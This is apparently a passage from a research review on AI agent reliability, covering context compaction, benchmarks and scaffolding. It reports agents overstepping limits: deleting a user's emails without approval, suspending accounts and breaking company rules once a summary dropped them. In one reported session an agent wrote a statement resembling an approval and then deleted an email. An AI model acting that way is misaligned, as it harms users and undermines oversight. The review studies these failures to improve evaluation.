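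Agents may also break prohibitions more often as a conversation grows, even when the prohibitions are still in the context. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites a study by Gamage from the same year in which this happened. The developer's ban on pushing to the main branch is one such prohibition.

### An inbox and a missing instruction

Compaction can remove the rule altogether. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced an incident in which a user reported that an assistant had deleted her emails without permission. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suggest which emails to delete from an inbox of 460, and told it "don't act until I tell you to".

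The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, so the agent could not read them all before the harness compacted its context at 100,000. The agent then continued from the summary and a short message such as "Keep going." Nobody approved a deletion, but the delete tool worked without approval, so the instruction was the only safeguard against one.

| | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
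| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

In 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions, the summary had dropped the rule. One of those summaries also described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions, so "Keep going" would look like permission to an agent reading it.

The 100 sessions are not all independent, because Wang and colleagues made 20 runs up to the point of compaction and continued each with five different phrases. The zero before compaction therefore rests on 20 separate runs and is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The rule survived in five of the 20 summaries, which account for 25 of the 100 sessions. The other 15 summaries omitted it, although the compaction prompt had a heading for the user's constraints and preferences.

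The overall rate of violations depends on how often the summary drops the rule and on what the agent does in each case:

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{dropped})\,v_{\text{dropped}} + P(\text{kept})\,v_{\text{kept}}.$$

In the inbox experiment, agents lost the rule in 75 of 100 sessions. They deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%) and in two of the 25 where they kept the rule (8%), so the overall deletion rate was 0.75 × 37% + 0.25 × 8% = 30%. Most agents that lost the rule still deleted nothing. An experiment that measures only how often agents lose a rule, or only how often they break it in one of these two groups, can't predict how often a real agent will break it.

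### How often summaries keep a rule

To measure how often rules survive compaction, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called CONPACT. They wrote 15 rules, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and added each to the user's first message in 50 long histories each from ordinary chats, tool-using agents and research agents. After compaction, another model judged whether the rule was still in the summary. They also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real bug reports and that coding agents had in their context from the start.

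The table shows the percentage of rules that survived. Anthropic's prompt is for a general summary, while the Pi prompt, which the open-source assistant OpenClaw uses, has the heading for constraints.

| Compaction method | Chats | Tool use | Research | Bug reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 17.5 |
| LLMLingua-2 (drops less important words) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
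| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic prompt | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.6 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 1.3 | 18.5 | 8.4 | 21.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 0 | 36.3 | 19.6 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic prompt | 28.3 | 53.7 | 26.0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Pi prompt | 6.7 | 88.4 | 98.0 | – |

Wang and colleagues report that the methods kept only 17% of the added rules on average. This average weights every method equally, including the two in the first rows, which kept almost nothing. By the table's figures, the open-weight models that write summaries kept 9% and GPT-5.4 mini kept 50%, even though its histories were more than twice as long. The largest commercial models were too expensive to test. The 17% is a poor guide to how any particular harness will perform, because changing the prompt alone moved the share of rules GPT-5.4 mini kept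 from 26% to 98% on research histories and from 28% to 7% on chats.

Lack of space doesn't explain these losses. A rule takes about a dozen tokens, and the summaries that gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 wrote for the longest histories averaged roughly 350 to 860. The length of the history mattered much more. About 90% of rules survived after 10,000 tokens of tool use, and that share fell as the history grew, while the length of the summaries hardly changed.

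Rules near the end of the history survived more often. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the first message of tool-use histories, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message, so a rule that the developer gives at the start of a session is the most likely to be lost. On the same histories with Anthropic's prompt, adding the words "This is an important constraint" raised the share of rules that gpt-oss-120b kept from 9% to 22%. Repeating a rule also helped, but repetitions beyond about ten added little. An explicit request to preserve the user's rules raised the share kept in chats from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3.

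Wang and colleagues made each chat by joining about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so the chats come closest to a session with many switches. Most methods did worst on them. But the chats also contained far more user messages than the other histories, so we can't attribute the worse results to the changes of task.

Adding the rules also made the histories artificial, because the agents had produced them without seeing the rules and so followed the rules only by chance. If a user asks for numbers written out as words and the next hundred replies contain digits, a summariser might reasonably conclude that the instruction no longer applies. The bug reports avoid this problem because their constraints were there from the start. Most methods had higher retention on the bug reports, but none exceeded 28.6%, so the artificial histories don't explain the whole loss.

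Losing a real constraint had milder consequences. Wang and colleagues had an agent choose between two actions. After compaction, it chose the one that obeyed the bug report 80% to 86% of the time. Adding the constraint back raised this to 93% to 98%. With LLMLingua-2, which kept fewer than 1% of the constraints, the agent still complied 80% of the time. Many of the constraints may have been things a competent programmer would do anyway, or the agent may have inferred them from the rest of the history.

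### Rules that had faded before compaction

CONPACT also shows that a rule can lose much of its influence before any summary drops it. In one test, gpt-oss-120b could use tools freely, and a judge checked whether it obeyed six of the rules. Without the rule, it happened to comply in 28% of cases. With the rule at the start of the full 100,000-token history, it complied in 73%, and after the history was compacted into a summary, in 32%. When the researchers added the rule at the end of the summary, it complied in 99.7%.

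Compaction thus reduced the agent's performance by about 42 percentage points, but performance was already about 26 points lower than with a short context and a rule placed just before the request. The test changed context length and rule position together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

For smaller models, a rule at the start of a long history had almost no effect. Qwen3-30B, choosing between two actions, complied in 44.5% of cases without the rule and 45.7% with it. After compaction it complied in 59.8%, even though fewer than one in five summaries contained the rule. Compaction can therefore improve compliance when a model has already stopped using the rule. Avoiding compaction to preserve the developer's instruction would not have helped this model.

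### What agents do when the rule is gone

Chen measured the effect on actions with a test called ConstraintRot. An agent receives a rule, such as a ban on sending emails outside the company, and then does other tasks. Later it gets a request it can carry out only by breaking the rule, and a program checks its tool call. The tests covered seven models and nine rules. Chen also studied deliberate attacks on the summary, but the results here come from ordinary compaction unless stated otherwise.

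No agent broke a rule while the rule was in the full context. After compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% for agents that had never received it. Rates after compaction varied widely by model. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 each did in 59% of runs. Chen points out that DeepSeek broke the rule more often after compaction than when it had never received it (37%), and suggests that a summary can make the forbidden task seem normal. But each condition had only 27 runs, so the difference is 16 runs with violations versus 10, which could be chance.

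In these tests, agents broke the rule only when the summary omitted it. In a sample of 81 compaction runs that three models judged, they broke it in none of the 18 runs where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary omitted it. In a larger comparison, which included runs with attacks, the rates were 0% and 38%. GLM-5.1 had done well in the main test because it wrote better summaries. When Chen gave it summaries he had edited by hand, it broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the rule and in none when he put it back.

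Chen gave three models summaries written by each of the three. The models broke rules in 7% to 13% of runs with GLM's summaries and in 33% to 93% with DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that the summariser drives the failures and not the agent, but the agent also matters. With DeepSeek's summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke rules in 33% of runs and DeepSeek itself in 93%. Each figure comes from only 15 runs.

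Compaction increased violations most for rules that a model would not follow without being told. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emails in other languages, but by only 6 points for rules such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Training already discourages such disclosures, so the agent doesn't depend on the context to avoid them. The ban on pushing to the main branch is closer to a company rule, because pushing to main is fine in a project that allows it.

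Violations rose with repeated compaction, from 0% with none to 78% after four rounds, so a long session with many interruptions is riskier than one with a single summary. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules in a user message, 45 for rules in stored memory and 33 for rules in a tool's output. It had no effect on rules in the system message, which the harness did not summarise.

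### Omissions by models and by researchers

Chen made omissions more likely by giving the summariser a tight word limit. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as he cut the limit from 300 words to 15, which is barely enough to describe the task, let alone a rule. However, the rates were no lower in tests with existing agent software. With the standard summariser of LangMem, a memory library, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%.

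In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) themselves chose what the summary would leave out. In one of their simulated tasks, an agent has to inspect a failed software release and prepare a plan to restore the previous version. The agent must not carry out the restoration, and if a check fails, it must wait for the person in charge. The check fails, and a tool for restoring the previous version becomes available.

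Five models did four such tasks. They broke the rules in 0% of runs when they had the full context or a summary that included the rules, and in 87% when they had a summary that omitted them. The two summaries in the published example have the same objective but differ in the rules, so the experiment is good evidence that a summary is safe in these tasks if it states the rules.

The 87% figure should be treated with more caution because Ying and colleagues chose the four tasks for having produced many violations before. Across all ten tasks in the earlier test, the rate was 62%. The example summary also changes "prepare a rollback plan" to "recover the production API" and adds that a direct rollback is available, so an agent that reads only the summary has good reason to go ahead. Even so, some models were careful without being told to be. Given a summary that described abusive accounts as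 "ready for enforcement", one model suspended them, while another asked for approval first.

Ying and colleagues also claim that neither a missing rule nor the opportunity to break it causes much harm on its own. For a missing rule, this is true by definition, because they count only violations that take effect, and an agent without the forbidden tool can't commit one. The informative comparison is among agents that had the tool, which broke the rules in 9% of 300 runs with the rules in view and in 55% without them.

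The table compares the three experiments by who wrote the summary and whether it contained the rule.

| Experiment | Author of the summary | Violations, rule kept | Violations, rule missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | Model, ordinary prompt | 2 of 25 (8%) | 28 of 75 (37%) |
| Chen, sample of 81 | Model, tight word limit | 0 of 18 (0%) | 25 of 63 (40%) |
| Ying and colleagues, four tasks | Researchers | 0 of 100 (0%) | 87 of 100 (87%) |

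When models wrote the summaries, agents without the rule broke it in about four runs out of ten. The tasks and models differ too much for the similarity between 37% and 40% to mean much, but both figures are far below 87%. Ying and colleagues show what an agent may do once a rule is missing, but not how often rules go missing. The best evidence on that comes from the inbox experiment and the bug reports, where ordinary summarisers dropped rules that had been part of the task all along.

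### Why restating the rule sometimes fails

Restoring the rules reduced violations from 62% to 0% in Ying and colleagues' ten tasks, but only from 30% to 13% in the inbox. The contrast is smaller than it appears, since Ying and colleagues' agents also broke rules in 9% of runs on other tasks with the rules in full view. The choice of model can't fully explain the remaining difference, because the inbox agent, gpt-oss-120b, obeyed almost perfectly in CONPACT when the rule came right after the summary.

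One difference is the number of decisions the agent makes. CONPACT tests a single response, and Ying and colleagues' tasks end after a few steps. The inbox agent could work through another 100,000 tokens of emails after one reminder, and a single deletion counted as failure. If an agent obeys 99.7% of the time and its decisions are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 46 decisions is $1 - 0.997^{46}$, or about 13%. This matches the observed figure only by coincidence, because the 99.7% is based on very few failures, but the calculation shows how a reminder that nearly always works can still fail in a long session.

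The rules were also worded differently. "Don't act until I tell you to" leaves the agent to decide what counts as acting and whether the user has given permission. In one failed session, the agent wrote a statement that resembled an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. The rule in Ying and colleagues' example names the forbidden action and the person to wait for, and the agent has a tool for contacting that person. Chen's ban on outside emails doesn't depend on permission, so an agent has no approval to imagine.

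The summary could also contradict the reminder in the inbox experiment. Wang and colleagues added the reminder to the next user message, alongside "Keep going", and left the summary unchanged, even where it described the job as deleting emails. In Ying and colleagues' ten tasks, the agents kept the full original instructions and never saw a misleading summary. A harness that adds the developer's rule to a summary containing "next step: push the fix to main" would likewise give the assistant two conflicting instructions.

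These explanations could all be true, and no experiment has separated them. An experiment that did would have to repeat the inbox test separately with a corrected summary, with a more precise rule, and with a reminder before every batch of emails.

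## Benchmarks that vary the setting

An agent can also do worse in an unfamiliar setting even when nobody interrupts it. The developer's assistant may work well in her project but fail a colleague who words requests differently, uses other tools or has stricter rules. Switch-SWE gives agents the same tasks with and without the change, but tests of a new setting can rarely do this. Researchers can change one detail of a task, which shows what caused any drop in performance but little about the effect of larger changes. Or they can move the agent to a different domain or application, which is closer to real life but changes many things at once.

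### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues change details one kind at a time, and also repeat each task under identical conditions. They group their twelve metrics under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency covers the steps and cost of repeated runs as well as their outcome, and robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps under changed conditions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success, and safety combines how rarely it breaks rules with how little harm results. Four of their formulas, with the first rearranged, are

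$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\bigl[1-4\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)\bigr], \qquad R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right),$$

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2, \qquad R_{\text{Saf}} = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}}).$$

Suppose an agent attempts three airline tasks five times each. It succeeds five times on the first, four times on the second and never on the third, so its accuracy is 60%. Outcome consistency depends on $\hat{p}_t$, the share of successful runs on task $t$. The three tasks score 1, 0.36 and 1, which average 0.79. The third task scores 1 because failing every time counts as perfectly consistent.

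If accuracy drops to 54% when customers rephrase their requests, prompt robustness is 54/60, or 0.9. The Brier score compares the agent's stated confidence $c_i$ after a run with the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always gives 90% confidence scores 0.67 here, and one that always gives 60% scores 0.76. If the agent breaks a rule in three of the 15 runs, with an average severity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, then $S_{\text{comp}}$ is 0.8, $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 0.5, and the safety score is 0.9.

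The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require agents to browse the web, read files and run code. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 have faults such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous descriptions. To test robustness, they had GPT-4o rewrite the requests with typos and abbreviations, made tool calls fail at random, and changed names and formats, such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

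### Has reliability improved less than accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. In their preprint, which covered 14 models, accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, according to *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a summary by the software company causaLens.

These slopes are out of date because the preprint's formula wrongly gave a consistency of zero to any task on which the runs disagreed, so four successes in five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36. Agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file they had access to or on public websites. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its scores, describes the corrections and reports the same pattern for newer models. It adds that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

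The table gives Princeton's scores for Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning (December 2025), and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The "Twice in a row" column is pass^2, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Airline accuracy | Twice in a row | Airline reliability | GAIA accuracy | GAIA outcome consistency | GAIA reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 12% | 0.70 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.69 |
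| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 53% | 0.81 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 73% | 0.89 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.79 |

With $K$ runs per task, accuracy $\bar{p}$ and outcome consistency are enough to work out pass^2:

$$\text{pass}^2 = \bar{p} - \frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{1-C_{\text{out}}}{4}.$$

The paper specifies five runs per task, but the airline scores are consistent with three. Assuming three runs, the calculation for GPT-5.2, which has an outcome consistency of 0.795 on airline tasks, gives 0.603 − 1.5 × 0.205/4, or about 0.53.

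Measured by the chance of two successes in a row, reliability improved as much as accuracy. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, that chance rose by 62 percentage points on airline tasks, and accuracy rose by 59. The overall reliability score rose by only 0.19, partly because its consistency metric ignores, by design, whether the agent succeeds or fails. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku was the least accurate of the 15 models, but because it almost always failed, it tied with three of the four most accurate models for the highest outcome consistency. As such an agent improves, it will often start to solve many tasks only some of the time, which lowers its consistency.

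Robustness scores had little room to improve. Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.98 on airline tasks, because it solved only a fifth of them and so had little accuracy to lose. The test of tool failures may also be too easy. The researchers made 20% of calls fail, but in the paper's pseudocode the harness retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so only about 2% of all calls would reach the agent as failures. Most models scored at or near 1 on this test, though GPT-5.2 kept only 62% of its GAIA accuracy.

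On airline tasks, most of the rise in the overall score comes from predictability, which went from 0.38 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.84 for GPT-5.5. Some of that gain comes from higher accuracy. An agent that always claims full confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it seems more predictable when it succeeds more often. GPT-5.2 scored 0.70, less than the 0.76 it would have scored by claiming 60% confidence on every task. Its confidence was also a weak guide to which tasks it would fail. Given one success and one failure, it had expressed more confidence in the success 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

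Safety scores on airline tasks also rose, from 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.96 for GPT-5.5, but safety doesn't count towards the overall score. In transcripts graded by GPT-4o, which may have missed some violations, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 5%. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

The claim that reliability has lagged therefore holds for consistency and for predicting which tasks an agent will fail, but not for rule-breaking or the chance of serving two customers correctly in a row. The newest of the 15 models dates from May 2026, so the scores don't cover Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

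GPT-5.2 lost about 13% of its accuracy on airline tasks and 27% on GAIA when requests were rephrased. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks differ because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start a completely different search.

Accuracy on one benchmark is still a fairly good guide to accuracy on the other. The tracker's overall scores are averages of the two benchmarks, so each agent's airline score can be calculated from its overall score and Princeton's GAIA score. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between the benchmarks is about 0.86 for accuracy and 0.6 for reliability. Much of this correlation comes from newer models being better at both. Agents of middling ability can rank differently on the two benchmarks. One answered 47% of GAIA's questions and solved 59% of the airline tasks, while another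 answered 32% and solved 68%. With only 26 airline tasks, the difference in their airline scores could be chance.

### Customer service under different rules

τ-bench and its successors move an agent between whole domains. Each domain has its own tools, its own database and a policy document that the agent must follow, as *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) explains. The policy matters because an agent can't deduce a company's rules from general knowledge. Two airlines may handle the same cancellation differently, and a sensible refund under one policy breaks the other. The agent has to find the rule that applies, check the customer's record and then make the right change, or refuse to make it, even if the customer insists.

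The original benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres et al., 2025) added telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent may have to talk the customer through fixing their own phone instead of fixing it directly. τ-trait, another extension, adds telehealth tasks and customers with more varied personalities. According to *CAST* (2026), τ-trait has 218 tasks, but only 18 are in telecom and 20 in telehealth, so a single telecom task changes the telecom score by more than five percentage points.

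Telecom tasks may be harder than retail tasks, so a lower score in telecom wouldn't show that the setting is less familiar to the agent. A fair test would keep the customers, tools and requests the same and change only the policy, for instance by shortening the refund period. The agent should then refuse some requests it granted before.

The setting may also be familiar to the agent. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) trains agents on a dataset called AReaL before testing them on τ²-bench. A high score after such training is evidence that the agent has learned customer service, but weak evidence that it could handle a domain it has never seen.

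Researchers also report results in ways that make domains hard to compare. *Rollout-Time Intervention* gives success over one to four repeated runs separately for retail, airline and telecom, whereas *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports one average success rate across all three. An agent that solves 90% of retail tasks and 30% of telecom tasks has the same average for those two domains as one that solves 60% of each. *MAD-OPD* also uses a benchmark release that corrects more than 75 airline and retail tasks, so its scores aren't comparable with those from earlier releases. Even on the 26 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues consider sound, GPT-5.5 failed about one run in five.

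The customers are artificial. In *T1-Bench* (2026), a similar benchmark, a model plays the customer, with instructions to be concise, to work towards completing the task within a set number of turns, and to ask only for things the tools can do. Real customers ramble, leave out the booking number and ask for things the tools can't do, and some give up before the task is finished.

Benchmark scores could be too high because simulated customers avoid requests that an agent would have to refuse, or too low because a real person might notice a mistake that the simulated customer lets pass. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated users with people on all 165 original τ-bench tasks, including how they communicate, give information and ask for clarification.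 Until such comparisons are routine, a τ-bench score measures how well an agent serves one particular model playing a customer.

### Unfamiliar applications and accounts

The airline and shop tasks in τ-bench use tools that researchers invented. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on copies of real applications, such as Slack, Instagram, Notion and the office suite Lark. The agents reach these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The benchmark has 173 tasks and 24 tool servers, 12 of which depend on a user's account.

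Testing on real accounts would expose private data and be hard to repeat. The researchers therefore set up test accounts and sent valid and deliberately faulty calls to the real servers. They had a language model write programs that imitate the responses. The programs store changes, so an event that an agent adds to a calendar is still there when the agent checks again. They also copy the real error messages for the cases covered, such as adding an event to a calendar that doesn't exist.

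MCP-Persona tested more than ten models, and even the best had trouble with some tasks. The paper attributes this to agents exploring too few of the available functions and missing account information that the request doesn't mention. For example, an agent asked to move "the team meeting" has to search the calendar to find out which meeting the user means. Giving agents ready-made instructions for an application helped, but a large performance gap remained. GPT-5 was among the leading models tested, so newer models may do better.

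The researchers made the requests vague to resemble those of real users, so a failure may come from the vague wording as much as from the unfamiliar application. To separate the two causes, they would have to give agents the same requests with every detail spelled out.

The benchmark also has a mixed subset, whose tasks need more than one server. A hypothetical example is finding a document in Notion, reading the deadline and adding it to a Lark calendar. The agent has to choose among more tools and carry the right value from one application to the other. This is closer to office work than a task in a single application, but each task still has one goal. The subset doesn't test whether an agent can leave the Notion document half-edited, do something unrelated in Slack and come back. A lower score on mixed tasks could also reflect their length, since a task that spans two applications probably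 takes more steps than a task in one.

### A new model with an old history

The model can change while the applications and the task stay the same. For example, a harness might give easy jobs to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model, passing on the history each time. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how that history affects the new model. Their agents worked through series of tasks in web shopping, travel planning and web search. Later tasks depended on earlier ones, such as buying a part that fitted the agent's previous purchases. The model changed once, after about a quarter, half or three quarters of the series.

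A model generally did better after taking over from a stronger model, and worse after taking over from a weaker one, than when it had done the whole series itself. In web shopping, Qwen3.5-4B gained about 35 percentage points when it continued the work of Qwen3.5-27B, which is about seven times its size.

These effects may arise because the stronger model leaves better work behind, so the new model starts with the right purchases and has a better chance of choosing the right next part. To check this, Choi and colleagues compared only runs in which both histories had the same pattern of successes and failures. The effects became smaller but mostly kept their direction. This doesn't rule out the explanation entirely, because two correct histories can still differ in how much useful information they contain.

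They report that the effect of a swap correlates with the gap in ability between the models, at 0.93 without this check and 0.91 with it. These correlations are probably too high. The effect and the gap are both calculated by subtracting the new model's own score without a swap, so random variation in that score alone would produce a positive correlation.

The new model also copied how the previous one worked. On its own, Qwen3.5-4B searched the shop with short queries and in one case bought the wrong item. With the larger model's history, it wrote more detailed queries and bought the right one. Choi and colleagues measure such shifts as

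$$\pi = \frac{b_{\text{swap}} - b_{\text{new}}}{b_{\text{old}} - b_{\text{new}}},$$

where $b_{\text{old}}$ and $b_{\text{new}}$ are the habits of the old and new models when each works alone, and $b_{\text{swap}}$ is the new model's habit after the swap. If the old model normally writes ten-word queries, the new one writes four-word queries, and the new one writes eight-word queries after the swap, then $\pi$ is 4/6, or about 0.67. A value of 0 means that the new model kept its own habit, and 1 means that it fully adopted the old one's.

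The shifts went in both directions. Qwen3.5-27B normally checked its purchases and mentioned the budget more often than the small model, but when given the small model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the small model. The shifts were weaker in web search, where long documents fill the history and the harness sometimes compacts it. Some copying would be expected if models infer the task from the history, since the history is a long list of examples of how to do the job.

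Choi and colleagues then edited the history at the swap, either deleting the old model's reasoning or replacing its record of each task with a summary. The table shows the average percentage of remaining tasks that the new model completed.

| Swap | Full history | Reasoning deleted | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |
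| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |

Both edits reduced copying, but this helped only when the old model was the weaker one. A weak model did about twice as well with a strong model's full history as with summaries of it. The summaries may have removed good examples to copy, or they may have removed facts, since the old model's reasoning also contains intermediate results and notes on what it found. Even with summaries, the stronger models did worse than when they did the whole series themselves.

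Based on these results, Choi and colleagues built a method that keeps the full history when a weaker model takes over. When a stronger model takes over, the method summarises only the parts that weaker models wrote. With repeated swaps in web shopping and travel planning, it generally did better than always passing on the full history or summarising it regardless of which model wrote it.

If a harness gives the customer-complaints report to a cheap model and then returns the invoice bug to a better one, these results favour summarising the cheap model's work and leaving the earlier work on the bug unchanged. The developer's rule about the main branch would also be kept, because she gave it before the cheap model took over. Any rule she added during the report would be in the summarised part and could easily be lost.

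## Trials of scaffolding that keeps tasks apart

Choi and colleagues' method selects text to summarise based on which model wrote it. A harness can also sort the history by task, so that an agent returning to the invoice bug sees its earlier work on the bug but not the hour it spent on customer complaints. Chang and colleagues built the Resumption Context Manager, a plug-in that does this, after reading the logs of failed Switch-SWE sessions. It runs in the OpenCode harness and edits only the copy of the history sent to the model, leaving the stored conversation and the files unchanged.

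### Sorting the history by task

For each new request $q_t$, the plug-in builds the context

$$\mathcal{C}_t = \text{Assemble}\bigl(q_t,\ \text{Route}(H_{<t}, Z_t),\ \{M_z\}_{z \in Z_t}\bigr),$$

where $H_{<t}$ is the history so far, $Z_t$ the task or tasks that the request belongs to, and $M_z$ a stored record of task $z$.

Suppose the developer writes "now finish the invoice date". The router first assigns this request to a task. It makes a separate call to a model, by default the coding model itself, to compare the request with a list of known tasks and with her earlier messages. The comparison uses the goal of the request, any mention of a task, file paths and names from the code. The assignment holds until her next message.

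The router next selects the history of the bug fix. It keeps each request together with the actions and tool results that followed it, so the agent never sees a test result without the command that produced it. Shared instructions, related tasks and exchanges that belong to no known task also stay visible. If the router's confidence in the assignment is below 0.8, the agent gets the full history. This is safer because a wrong assignment could hide requirements the agent needs, while the full history leaves it no worse off than without the plug-in.

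The last step adds the record of the task's goal, constraints, progress, pending work, relevant files and open questions. Another model call updates it as the agent completes exchanges. The record distinguishes what the user required, what the tools showed and what the agent only claimed, and it cites the messages that the constraints and progress come from. The user's requests and the most recent exchanges stay word for word. Older actions and tool results drop out only if the record covers them.

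The router might assign the developer's ban on pushing to the main branch to the bug task and leave it out of the context while the agent writes the report. Switch-SWE can't detect this failure because it doesn't score the interrupting tasks.

### What routing and memory each add

Chang and colleagues tested routing alone and then routing with memory. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

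| Set-up | Uninterrupted | Switched | Switched, near | Switched, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.5 | 31.5 | 34 | 29 |
| with routing | 45.5 | 42.5 | 42 | 43 |
| with routing and memory | 46.0 | 47.0 | 46 | 48 |
| GLM-5.3 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 46 | 40 |
| with routing | 49.5 | 46.5 | 46 | 47 |
| with routing and memory | 49.5 | 48.5 | 49 | 48 |

With both parts of the plug-in, the gap in scores between uninterrupted and switched sessions almost disappears. Uninterrupted scores hardly change, so the plug-in doesn't simply make the agents better programmers.

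Routing accounts for 11.0 of the 15.5 points that DeepSeek gained and for 3.5 of GLM-5.3's 5.5. Carry-over would have caused about two thirds of the damage if routing prevented only carry-over and memory prevented only state loss, but the version with routing also includes an instruction for the harness to preserve every task's requirements, progress and pending work during compaction, which should reduce state loss. Routing also shortens the context, so calls may be faster and compaction rarer. Nobody tested memory without routing. Some failures might be preventable by either one, and routing would get the credit for those because it was added first.

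The evidence is much stronger for DeepSeek than for GLM-5.3. With the same margin of nine or ten points as in the main Switch-SWE results, DeepSeek's total gain is clearly more than chance, but GLM-5.3's is not. The extra gain from memory, nine tasks for DeepSeek and four for GLM-5.3, is not clearly more than chance in either model.

The test also favoured the router, because every request in Switch-SWE names the folder of its task and the router takes file paths into account. A real developer who writes "now finish the invoice date" gives the router less information. Chang and colleagues don't report how often the router chose the wrong task or fell back on the full history. They tested the plug-in themselves, in one harness with two models, on the benchmark whose failures had inspired its design.

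They give no token counts for these runs either. A filtered history is shorter, but it changes with every switch, so the provider can reuse less of its earlier computation. The routing and memory calls also use extra tokens.

### Dozens of office tasks in one session

*CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) tested isolation and structured memory on office work. Its agents, built on models from 2025, used Word, Excel and PowerPoint by clicking and typing as a person would. Each session had 12 to 46 tasks in one prompt and lasted at most six hours.

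CORPGEN is software that runs on top of such an agent. It delegates research and the use of applications to subagents, which work in their own contexts and return only a structured result. Its memory has three layers: working notes that reset each work cycle, stored plans and summaries, and a store searched by similarity. When the context passes 4,000 tokens, CORPGEN keeps tool calls, task changes, plan updates and errors word for word and summarises the rest. It skips any task that has failed three times.

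The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed. UFO2 is an agent for Windows applications. The other two are versions of OpenAI's computer-use model, one of which has a hierarchical structure.

| Agent | 12 tasks | 23 tasks | 35 tasks | 46 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| UFO2 with CORPGEN | 8.3 | 17.4 | 11.4 | 8.7 |
| OpenAI model | 16.7 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 8.7 |
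| OpenAI model with CORPGEN | 16.7 | 13.0 | 14.3 | 16.3 |
| Hierarchical version | 25.0 | 17.4 | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| Hierarchical version with CORPGEN | 25.0 | 21.7 | 20.0 | 17.4 |

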